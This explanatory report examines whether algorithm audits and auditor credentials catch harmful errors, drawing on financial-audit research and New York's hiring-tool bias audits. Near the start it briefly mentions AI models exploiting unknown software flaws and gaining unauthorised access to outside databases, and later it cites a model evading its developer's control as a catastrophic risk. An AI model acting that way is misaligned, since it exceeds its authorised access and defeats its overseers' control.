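# Whether Algorithm Audits and Auditor Certification Catch the Errors That Cause Harm

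## What audits and certificates promise, and which errors matter

In an algorithm audit, an auditor examines an algorithmic system against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The system can be a short program that calculates benefit payments or a large general-purpose AI model. Governments now require some audits and encourage others, hoping that an outsider will find failures before they hurt anyone. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to retain an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California has created a registry of AI auditors and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent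 audits of AI models* that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, supports a proposed federal requirement.

Part of the pressure comes from events. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve other authors, points to AI models that have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Meanwhile the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

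Supporters of algorithm audits and auditor credentials often argue from financial audit, where outside accountants have checked company books for generations. The comparison is useful because researchers have measured how accountants perform. But how much harm audits and credentials prevent also depends on the kind of examination, since the word "audit" covers very different ones, and on which errors one counts.

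### Audits, evaluations and certificates

Testers and certifiers share a vocabulary set by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far specified requirements are met. The requirements have to exist before the audit starts. For example, an examiner audits a hotel by checking its rooms against the chain's cleaning rules and recording which rules the staff broke.

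"Evaluation" is a looser term than "audit". Someone who times how long a phone battery lasts has evaluated the phone, even if no rule sets a minimum battery life and nobody decides whether the phone passes. Much of the work on AI models is evaluation of this kind, in which a researcher gives a model a set of questions and publishes its score. An auditor can use the score as evidence, but the score alone does not establish that the model meets any requirement. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, likewise treats testing an object, which yields information about it, as a separate step from vouching for it.

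When a third party takes that separate step, it is called certification. ISO/IEC defines a third party as one that is independent of whoever provides the object and has no interest in it as a user. A company that vouches for its own product has only made a declaration. The object can be almost anything, and what a certificate shows depends on what the object is. The safety mark on a kettle certifies a product, because kettles of that design passed certain electrical tests. A bakery's food-safety certificate covers an organisation. It shows that the bakery's cleaning and storage routines meet a standard, but not that anyone tested today's bread. Similarly, an AI management-system certificate covers a company's procedures and doesn't show how any one system behaves. A first-aid certificate covers a person, who passed a course but may not recognise a heart attack when one happens. Practitioner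 certification for algorithm auditors is also a credential of this kind.

Accreditation applies one level up, to the laboratory that tests the kettles. A national authority confirms that the laboratory is competent and impartial, but does not assess the kettles themselves. All of these checks can be done properly without anyone examining the thing that fails. For example, a certified auditor from an accredited firm might examine and approve a developer's procedures without ever running the model.

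An auditor from outside a company is not necessarily independent of it. If a consultant audits on the company's behalf and under its control, ISO/IEC class the work as first-party, the same as an internal audit. An external auditor does not work for the auditee, the organisation being audited, though the auditee may well pay the fee.

### What goes by the name of an AI audit

Audit terms are used much less consistently in AI. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, published when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, found no settled understanding of "algorithmic audit". In a law, the term might refer to a company assessing itself or to independent investigators with access to the company's data. Usage had changed little by September 2026, when the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* used "third-party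 assessment" to cover assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) is a scoping review, a survey that maps what a field has published. Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, all about audits that look beyond the model to how the parts of an AI system work together and how the system fits its surroundings. They use aviation as their model. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the manufacturer had updated the control software without adequate review and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors. In an aviation audit of how such parts fit together, an independent outside auditor follows a traceable procedure under a standard and tests the whole system when the fault may lie in the system as a whole.

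The AI documents mostly met only the requirement to look at the whole system, and they met it because the reviewers had selected for it. In all, 65.5% proposed or conceptualised an audit approach instead of applying an existing one. Most lacked an external, independent auditor, and nearly 75% took an internal approach. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that these exercises resemble evaluations more than audits.

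The figures describe only part of the research literature, so they don't show that three quarters of all AI audits are internal. The searches ended in November 2024 and ran mainly through academic databases, which would miss most of the work consultancies do for paying clients. The review also left out audits of a model on its own. The figures do suggest that a legislature ordering an audit of a complete AI system cannot assume that a tested method already exists.

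### Errors by cause and by harm

An error here means any way a system, or people's use of it, departs from what it should do. Errors can be sorted by cause. Some systems are designed for the wrong goal. The designers of a hiring tool may want good workers but train it to predict which applicants past managers would have promoted. The tool can then predict its target variable (the quantity it learns to predict) accurately and still pick the wrong people. Other errors start in the data, as when a benefits office merges the records of two claimants with the same name, or in the code, as when a programmer deducts an allowance twice. People can also misuse a sound system in deployment. For example, caseworkers might be given a score to help them decide whom to telephone first, but an office under pressure uses it to stop payments without telephoning anyone.

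Another kind of error is rare catastrophic behaviour, where a system acts acceptably in almost every situation and disastrously in one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists examples, including expert-level help in making a biological weapon, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

The cause of an error determines where an auditor can find evidence of it. The double deduction is visible in the source code and will also show up if someone works through a few claims by hand. Misuse in the benefits office appears in neither the code nor the hand calculations, since the program is doing what its developers intended. A wrong target variable may be plain from the design documents, yet the system may still perform excellently in tests. Rare behaviour may leave no trace until the conditions that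 trigger it arise. These classes overlap, as in the Boeing crashes, which involved both software and the people who had to work with it.

The other way to sort errors is by the harm they cause, which can vary enormously. Accountants have a related idea, materiality. An error is material if its size or kind would change the decisions of someone relying on the report. But the person relying on a report about a hiring tool is usually the employer, while the harm falls on the applicant. Statutory thresholds cover only certain kinds of harm. An Act of the Illinois General Assembly, which deals only with the largest AI models, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. It would not cover a simple benefits program that wrongly cut off 100,000 households, one letter at a time.

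A count of errors found is therefore a poor guide to an audit's value. The ordinary detection rate is the share of existing errors that an examination finds. The harm-weighted detection rate is the share of total harm that comes from the errors it finds:

harm-weighted detection rate = harm from the errors found ÷ harm from all the errors

Suppose a system has 100 errors, of which 99 cost $1,000 each and one costs $1 million. An auditor who finds the 99 smaller errors but misses the large one has a detection rate of 99%. Those 99 errors account for only $99,000 of the $1,099,000 total, so the harm-weighted detection rate is 9%. An auditor who finds only the $1 million error has a detection rate of 1% and a harm-weighted rate of 91%.

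Rare disasters count toward the total by their expected cost. An error with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage has the same expected cost as one that reliably does $1 million of damage a year, although an auditor looking for the rare error will probably not see it do any damage.

The measure is hard to use in practice. Its denominator includes the errors nobody found, so it can only be estimated from later discoveries or from tests in which someone plants known errors. It also needs a common unit for lost wages, a wrongful accusation and a death, and people will disagree about how much each should count. Because one or two large errors can dominate the total, a rate calculated from a handful of audits may change sharply when a single error is found. Even a rough version is still better than counting all errors equally.

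### Five links between an error and its correction

In 1981 the accounting scholar DeAngelo defined the quality of a financial audit as the joint probability that the auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, call this one of the two most cited definitions in their field. For algorithms, it helps to split discovery into three conditions, keep reporting as the fourth, and add a fifth, because reporting a problem does not fix it.

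An audit can catch an error only if the error is within its scope. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element gives no confidence that the pot is safe. Under the new Illinois law, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the requirement to write, publish and follow a safety framework, so a developer could in principle pass with a framework that overlooks the error that matters.

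To catch an error within its scope, an audit must also collect evidence that would show the error. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Davis and colleagues cite DeGrave's team, who described their work as an audit of AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the model's own performance, with figures such as the share of true cases it flagged. Those figures would not show whether a doctor misread the screen.

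Somebody then has to recognise what the evidence contains, which may take more than one kind of expert. In a radiology audit that Davis and colleagues cite, Mahajan's team wanted a radiologist and a data scientist to spend hours together reading every case in which the AI had failed.

Once the auditor has recognised the error, they must report it, and someone with the power to change the system must then act. Facebook's civil rights audit failed largely at this last step. It examined the company's policies more than its algorithms, but the German Marshall Fund recounts the case because the auditors did their part. Their 89-page report of July 2020 was severe and public, but nothing obliged Facebook to follow it. The company's chief operating officer promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all of them. The head of one campaign group said that the recommendations were only as good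 as the action Facebook took on them.

Each condition has some probability of holding for an error, given that all the earlier conditions hold. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the share of errors that an audit leads someone to correct. The values below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Link | Chance of passing, given the links before | Errors left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
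| In scope | 0.8 | 800 |
| Visible in the evidence | 0.5 | 400 |
| Recognised by the auditor | 0.7 | 280 |
| Reported | 0.8 | 224 |
| Acted on | 0.6 | 134 |

Only about 13% of the errors are corrected, even though no single value looks alarming. The detection rate is 28%, but it counts all errors that are recognized, whether or not they are corrected.

Suppose a training programme makes every auditor perfect at recognising errors, raising the probability of recognition from 0.7 to 1. The share of errors corrected rises from 13% to 19%. But if auditors see so little of the system that only 2% of in-scope errors are visible to them, the share corrected cannot exceed 2%, however much training, candour or follow-up improves, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor. This is the main reason to be careful with claims that a credential for auditors will make AI safer,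 since an exam mainly affects how well auditors recognise errors.

Averages across all errors can also mislead, because the links may not be equally strong for large and small errors. In the earlier system with 99 cheap errors and one that costs $1 million, the expensive error might be ten times less likely to be visible (0.05 instead of 0.5). With every other value as in the table, the expected detection rate would stay close to 28%, but the expected harm-weighted rate would be about 5%.

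The chain leaves out how an audit affects people's behaviour before and after it. A company that expects an auditor may fix problems beforehand, and a German Marshall Fund paper lists more careful internal processes among the aims of auditing. But a clean report can also protect a bad practice. The same paper cites the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle's work on the privacy assessments that US regulators have required of companies after violations. These assessments measured a firm against its own goals, and Hoofnagle found that doing well on them had little to do with good privacy practice. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it had lost several court rulings over its services, some of which suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

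## How often financial audits catch errors and fraud

In a financial audit, an external accountant examines a company's yearly accounts for misstatements, which are items that are wrong or missing because of a mistake or fraud. Nobody has a full list of misstatements to measure auditors against, so researchers have studied who exposes frauds, how often companies withdraw audited accounts, and how auditors change accounts before publication. The results are mixed, partly because an audit isn't designed to find everything.

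### From risk assessment to opinion

Suppose an auditor examines a retailer that makes $20 million a year before tax. The auditor first considers where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. Staff can easily miscount stock spread over a hundred warehouses, and managers whose bonuses depend on sales have a reason to record January's sales in December. Rent is harder to get wrong, so it needs less attention.

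Next the auditor sets a materiality amount. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax income, which is $1 million for this retailer, but in practice auditors use more judgment than that. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper's *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements* found that the amounts US auditors actually used varied with a client's income, revenues and assets, and did not seem to come simply from a rule of thumb. It also found that when auditors set the amount near the top of the normal range, they worked fewer hours and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, their clients were also more likely to have to restate their accounts later.

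The auditor then tests the retailer's controls, the procedures a company uses to catch its own errors. For example, if a second clerk must approve every payment, the auditor picks some payments and looks for the second signature. If the controls work, the auditor can do fewer direct checks of the figures, such as counting boxes in a warehouse, asking customers to confirm what they owe, and matching invoices to delivery notes. These checks usually cover a sample of items.

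Finally, the auditor adds up the misstatements, asks management to correct them, and gives an opinion. In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, meaning high confidence but not certainty.

Auditors plan this work with the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

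Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it.

Only detection risk is in the auditor's hands. Auditing standards generally ask for a "low" audit risk without giving a number, but 5% is a common benchmark, according to Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*. If inherent risk is 0.8 and control risk is 0.5, there is a 40% chance that a material misstatement reaches the auditor. To keep audit risk at 5%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125, so the auditor must catch seven out of eight. Other invented values give very different results:

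| The retailer | Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk allowed | Share the auditor must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex accounts, useless controls | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 94% |
| Complex accounts, fair controls | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 88% |
| Complex accounts, good controls | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 69% |
| Simple accounts, good controls | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |

Audit risk is 5% in every row. An auditor can reach that level with a detection rate of 94%, or with a detection rate of zero if the client's accounts are very likely to be right anyway. Auditing standards would still require some direct testing in the second case. So a 5% audit risk does not mean that auditors catch 95% of misstatements.

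The model is also only as accurate as the auditor's own judgments of the risks. Fraud by senior managers makes control risk especially hard to judge. A finance director who wants to inflate profits may be able to override the controls, so control risk can be close to 1 even in a company whose controls passed every test.

### What a clean sample shows

Sampling also limits what an auditor can find. Suppose a fraction *p* of the retailer's invoices are wrong and the auditor draws *n* invoices at random from a very large pile. Each invoice drawn has a 1 − *p* chance of being correct, so the chance that the sample contains no wrong invoices is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

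The auditor wants a sample large enough that, if the error rate were as high as *p*, a clean result would happen no more than 5% of the time. That requires (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms and solving for *n* gives the smallest sample that will do, rounded up to a whole number:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 5%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 invoices. If all 59 are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the invoices are wrong. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 correct invoices, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. The sample needed is roughly 3 ÷ *p*, so ruling out an error that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many invoices.

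The formula accounts for how common errors are, but not how much money they involve. If just one of 10,000 invoices is a $2 million fake, a random sample of 59 has a 0.6% chance of including it. Auditors partly address this by checking the largest items, but a manager who knows that can split the fake into many small ones. The calculation also assumes that the auditor will recognise a wrong invoice, but a good forgery looks correct. Sampling recorded invoices also won't reveal a debt that the company left out of its books.

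### Who brings fraud to light

External auditors expose only a small share of the frauds in large case collections. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, gathers cases from people who investigated them. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Tips first revealed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal audit, done by a company's own staff, found 15%, management review found 13%, and external audit found 2%.

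External auditors tended to find bigger frauds. ACFE breaks down losses by detection method for 1,044 cases, of which external auditors found 37, or 3.5%. Those 37 cases account for about 5% of the money lost in that group, estimated by multiplying the number of cases for each method by its average loss, with extreme losses capped.

Financial audits are not designed to find most of these frauds. About 90% of the cases involved stealing or misusing an employer's assets, with a median loss of $100,000. If a warehouse manager stole that much from the $20 million retailer, the loss would be far below the auditor's $1 million threshold, and an auditor who missed it would still have delivered what they promised. Only 6% of cases involved falsified financial statements, where the median loss was $1 million. The sample also includes small businesses and non-profits, some of which may have had no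 external audit.

For large listed companies, whose accounts must be audited, the best-known evidence comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They studied reported frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had prompted the revelation. The remaining 216 cases are, strictly speaking, alleged frauds, since such suits almost always settle without a verdict.

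In their October 2009 draft, Dyck and colleagues credit someone other than the company's own management and board with exposing 152 of the cases. Employees exposed 17% of these, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5%, or about 16 cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, 7%. In the 2007 working paper, the figures were 19% for employees, 14% for the media, 16% for industry regulators, 14% for auditors and 6% for the SEC.

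Weighting each case by the fines and settlements that followed lowers the auditors' share from 10.5% to 7%, while the media's rises to 24%. So there is little sign here that the few frauds auditors expose are the worst ones.

Auditors' share of the exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24% after US standard-setters gave them more responsibility for looking for fraud. Those changes followed the collapse of Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telecoms company, in accounting scandals in 2001 and 2002. The number of cases is small, and everyone was paying more attention to accounting at the time, but auditors seem to have been capable of exposing more fraud than they previously had.

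### Frauds that nobody exposes

All of these percentages are shares of the frauds that came out. To estimate how many did not, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and at that time one of the five largest accounting firms. They begin with an identity:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) ÷ Pr(caught given fraud)

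Researchers can observe the share of companies that commit fraud and get caught, but the chance that a fraudulent company gets caught is hard to estimate. If 3% of companies are caught and that chance is one in three, 9% must be committing fraud.

When Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books closely. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors were suspicious too. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected the collapse, so managers could not have refrained from misconduct in anticipation of it.

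The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud among them. If both assumptions hold, the chance of fraud being caught in normal times is the rate of exposed fraud at other companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients. The published totals imply that 51 of the 353 Andersen clients (14.4%) had an accounting restatement, compared with 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives an estimated chance of 0.34.

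Dyck and colleagues made the same calculation for four kinds of misconduct:

| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Estimated chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by way of an auditor | 21 | 0.29 |
| Restatements, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 0.47 |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 59 | 0.52 |

The best estimate in "How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" is that 33% of corporate fraud is detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The estimate combines fraud exposed by auditors with financial restatements, the two kinds that the new auditors of Arthur Andersen's former clients were most likely to find. On this estimate, about 10% of large US companies were committing securities fraud in an average year between 1998 and 2005.

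All of these figures are upper bounds if Andersen's clients were typical, because the extra scrutiny surely missed some of their fraud. If it caught only 80%, for example, the estimate of 0.33 should be 0.26.

They also include detection by anyone, such as employees and journalists. The 0.29 leaves out frauds that auditors would not expose under any amount of scrutiny, so it isn't an auditor's detection rate either. Combining the two studies gives a rough figure for auditors. Auditors exposed about 16 of the 216 known frauds, or 7%. If between a third and a half of all frauds become known, auditors publicly expose roughly 2% to 4% of the total.

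The reliability of the Andersen estimates depends mostly on whether Andersen's clients were typical. If they had committed 20% more fraud than other companies, the best estimate would rise from 0.33 to 0.40. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of actual or likely misconduct for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the experiment for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence that the extra cases came to light because of Andersen's collapse.

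The best estimate's weaker point is that 168 of its 189 cases are restatements, which do not establish fraud. A nervous new auditor might also insist on restating debatable items that another competent auditor would have left alone, which would make normal detection look worse than it was. The 0.29 figure for fraud exposed by auditors avoids some of this problem but is based on only 21 cases, seven of which were apparently at former Andersen clients.

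### Accounts that later prove wrong

Doxey and colleagues doubt that the Andersen results apply outside that period, and they reach a much more favourable view of auditors. They looked at US listed companies from 2005 to 2022 and counted how often a company later told investors not to rely on its audited accounts. On average this happened to about 3% of yearly accounts. The rate was 8.5% in 2005, fell below 5% by 2007, and has recently been between 1% and 2%. Weighted by the companies' market value, it was below 0.5% near the end of the period. Doxey and colleagues compare these rates with the 5% benchmark for audit risk and conclude that audit quality is very high. (One of the four holds a professorship funded by Ernst & Young, a large audit firm.)

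A low restatement rate shows that most audited accounts are right, or at least that nobody has shown them to be wrong, but it doesn't show how many errors the auditors caught. Doxey and colleagues discuss an imaginary auditor who does no work and approves everything. This auditor would usually be right, because most companies' accounts have no material misstatement. The last row of the earlier table has the same problem.

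Restatements also exclude errors that nobody discovers. Doxey and colleagues reply that 18 years gives errors plenty of time to surface, as executives leave and recessions expose weak companies. They cite a study of 6,702 yearly filings that the SEC had questioned, in which only 211 filings led to restatements that seemed related to the SEC's questions. This gives some reassurance about filings that look odd, but the SEC's staff were reviewing what the companies had filed, and a competent fraud may not look unusual in a filing.

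Another estimate comes from a survey of executives that Doxey and colleagues describe. None admitted to financial statement fraud when asked directly. The researchers also used a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true, so nobody has to admit to a particular one. This put the share of companies with such fraud in the past five years at 12.4%, but the 90% confidence interval, from 1.2% to 23.6%, is too wide to settle the disagreement.

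Restatements may also have fallen partly because of how companies label their errors. In a "Big R" restatement, a company reissues its accounts and warns investors about the old ones. In a "little r" restatement, the company judges that the error was immaterial to the earlier year and corrects the old figures in its next report, with less publicity. Doxey and colleagues counted only Big R restatements. These have fallen by more than 80% since 2005, and some companies seem to be ignoring the 5% rule of thumb to avoid them, according to Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal*.

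The SEC's accounting staff has also noticed that restatements became less common between 2013 and 2020 while the little r share jumped to about 76%, according to Grant Thornton's *SEC staff issues statement on assessing materiality*. The staff thought that some companies' analyses were biased towards finding errors immaterial. In the statement, reprinted in PLI's *SEC Speaks 2022* (2022), they say they often hear arguments that other factors make a numerically large error immaterial.

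Research by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, summarised by Eller College of Management (2021), found that immaterial errors indicated potential audit or reporting problems as well as, or better than, the material errors that led to restatements. A count that leaves out these quieter corrections will make audits look better than they are. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports serious deficiencies in 26% of the inspected Big Four audits in the 2022 and 2023 cycles. Such findings can understate audit quality, because an auditor who gathers too little evidence may still approve accounts that are correct.

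### Errors corrected before publication

Counts of fraud and restatements also leave out much of an auditor's useful work. If the retailer's auditor finds $3 million of January sales in the December figures and the retailer removes them, the published accounts are right and need no restatement. Accountants call such a correction an audit adjustment. Outsiders rarely see adjustments because companies publish only the final figures, but some researchers have obtained them.

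Much of this research comes from China. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2016), in *The effect of audit adjustments on earnings quality*, found that adjustments made earnings smoother and more persistent from year to year. They also improved the quality of accruals, the part of earnings that depends on accounting estimates and timing instead of cash received or paid. However, the adjustments did not reduce the break around zero that tends to appear in companies' reported earnings, with too few small losses and too many small profits. Researchers often take this break as a sign that managers are inflating results slightly to avoid reporting a loss. Lennox and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other countries.

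A company about to buy another with its own shares has a reason to overstate its earnings that a company paying cash does not, because a higher share price makes the purchase cheaper. Lennox, Wang and Wu (2018), in *Earnings management, audit adjustments, and the financing of corporate acquisitions*, compared audit adjustments at the two kinds of buyer before and after the deals. Auditors cut earnings by more in the audits just before share-financed purchases. Evidence from regulatory sanctions suggested that these cuts were justified rather than just cautious, but wording in the audit reports suggested that some irregularities remained in the published accounts.

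This is better evidence that audits work than any count of scandals, because it shows that auditors corrected more where managers had more reason to exaggerate. It also shows that they left some exaggeration uncorrected, and another study suggests one reason. Chen, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *What client and auditor attributes are associated with auditors' decision to require adjustments...*, found that auditors were generally more likely to cut the earnings of clients whose accounts depended heavily on managers' discretion. They were less likely to do so when the client's return on equity was just above the level it needed for a stock listing or a new share offering. In those cases, a small correction could have cut off the client's access to investors. Chen and colleagues conclude that auditors correct managers' bias, but not to the point of severely harming their clients.

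This lowers a harm-weighted detection rate, because investors are most likely to be misled by a misstatement that carries a company over such a threshold, and auditors held back in these cases. The auditors may well have recognised the errors, and the failure came at the reporting stage of the five-link chain.

*The Impact of Changes in the Reporting Environment on the Disposition of Proposed Audit Adjustments* uses auditors' working papers to trace 458 corrections that one of the four largest accounting firms proposed during 163 US audits in 2002. About 24% of them were never entered in the accounts. That share was much lower than in earlier studies, but 2002 was the year after Enron's collapse, when auditors and their clients were under unusual pressure.

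A waived adjustment isn't necessarily a failure, since it may be too small to matter. But *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, found in a large sample of US audits that material misstatements were more common when auditors waived adjustments. Waiving was also linked to managers' incentives to meet earnings targets. Auditors seem to have noticed the risk, because they worked longer and charged more the following year.

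*Weak Incentives for Audit Quality* (Kowaleski, 2022) examined audits of US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Most are privately owned, and many are audited mainly because the law requires it. Kowaleski compared the figures before and after the audit and found that firms switching to a larger auditor were more likely to record a material correction. At small audit firms, partners who specialised in broker-dealers did worse than other partners. The specialists charged less and worked fewer hours, and their knowledge of the industry apparently did not make up for the shorter hours.

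Adjustments cannot give a detection rate either, because researchers see the errors that auditors corrected but not the ones they missed. Chen, Krishnan and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Big 4 Auditors Enhance Audit Quality?* that the four largest firms in China were less likely than others to adjust their clients' reported earnings downward. This could mean that they missed more errors, or that their clients had made fewer to begin with. Extra duties do not necessarily help. Lennox and Wu (2022) found in *Mandatory Internal Control Audits, Audit Adjustments, and Financial Reporting Quality* that auditors corrected fewer misstatements after China made audits of internal controls mandatory.

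### Frauds that never happen

Audits may also deter fraud. A finance director who expects an auditor to write to customers may decide not to record sales to fictitious ones. Fraud counts do not measure this deterrent effect, and Dyck and colleagues acknowledge in their whistleblower study that they cannot use their data to measure how well anything prevents fraud.

Two invented cases show how much the gap matters. In both, 100 companies would publish fraudulent accounts if there were no audits. In the first case, fear of the auditor stops 50 of them, and auditors find and correct another 25 before publication. Of the 25 published frauds, auditors later expose one and other people expose seven. In the second case, audits deter nobody and auditors correct only five frauds before publication, leaving 95 published. Auditors later expose four of these and other people expose 28.

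The share of frauds that auditors expose doesn't show how many frauds audits prevent or correct. Suppose there are 100 frauds in each of two worlds, and audits prevent or correct 75 of them in one world and five in the other. In both worlds, about a third of the frauds that reach the published accounts come to light, and auditors expose one in eight of those, which is close to what Dyck and colleagues found for real companies.

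Even a little deterrence could be valuable because fraud is expensive. Dyck and colleagues estimate that it cost shareholders of US listed companies $254 billion in 2004, or 1.6% of the companies' value. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron, tightened the rules for company accounts and auditors. Complying with it cost companies an estimated $19.9 billion a year. If the Act reduced the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%, it would have saved about $25 billion, more than the cost of compliance, but Dyck and colleagues did not establish whether it had that effect.

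## What required audits of hiring tools and online platforms have examined and found

Laws that require audits of algorithms are much newer than those that require audits of company accounts, but two of them have already produced dozens of public reports. New York City began enforcing audits of automated hiring tools in July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union published their first required audits at the end of 2024. Each law specifies what auditors must examine, so the reports show how much an audit can miss because it falls outside those requirements, as well as some failures that auditors were required to look for and still missed.

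### New York's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen job applicants or employees being considered for promotion. It covers only software that scores, ranks or classifies people using machine learning or a similar technique, and only when the employer relies on the output alone, weights it more heavily than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as other factors therefore doesn't need an audit, even if another employer using the same software does.

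A covered employer can use the tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build or sell the tool and can't have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The required calculation is short. The auditor works out the selection rate for each group of applicants, then divides it by the rate for the group that the tool selected most often. The result is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 200 applicants in one group, or 15%, and 50 of 250 in another, or 20%:

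impact ratio = 15% ÷ 20% = 0.75

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. This tool's ratio is below 0.8, but it would have been exactly 0.8 if the tool had selected two more people from the first group. The rule isn't the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't set any minimum ratio.

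Auditors calculate the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which can reveal disparities that the separate figures don't show. In an example in the city's rules, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.979 and no racial or ethnic group is below 0.84, but Native American women are at 0.789. This is weak evidence of a disparity because there are only 17 women in that group, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

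The employer must then post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection rates and the ratios. The law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", according to the city's published guidance. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this one. The complaint page of the agency that enforces the law, New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists missing audits, summaries and notices as problems people can report, but not biased results.

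### Harms outside the ratio

The required calculation of impact ratios doesn't show whether a hiring tool picks good workers, because the auditor doesn't compare the tool's choices with how well people later do the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless, but its ratios would be close to 1 in any large group. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. An app that made such errors equally often for every group would also have ratios close to 1.

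The law also leaves out age and disability. Consumer Reports describes a tutoring company that settled a case with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had claimed that the company's software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A New York bias audit of such software could produce ratios close to 1, because the auditor would compare applicants by sex but not by age.

The calculation includes only people who have applied, and the law doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés or decides whom to invite. Suppose such software invites 900 men and 100 women, all of them apply, and the audited tool then selects 10% of each group. The ratio is 1 because the selection rates are equal, although 90 men and only 10 women advance.

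For tools that give scores, the auditor measures how many people in each group score above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Few employers use the median as their cut-off. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the selection rates are 16% and 4%, and a ratio based on the actual interviews would be 0.25. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues criticise the median for this reason in *Auditing the Audits*, since employers set their own cut-off scores.

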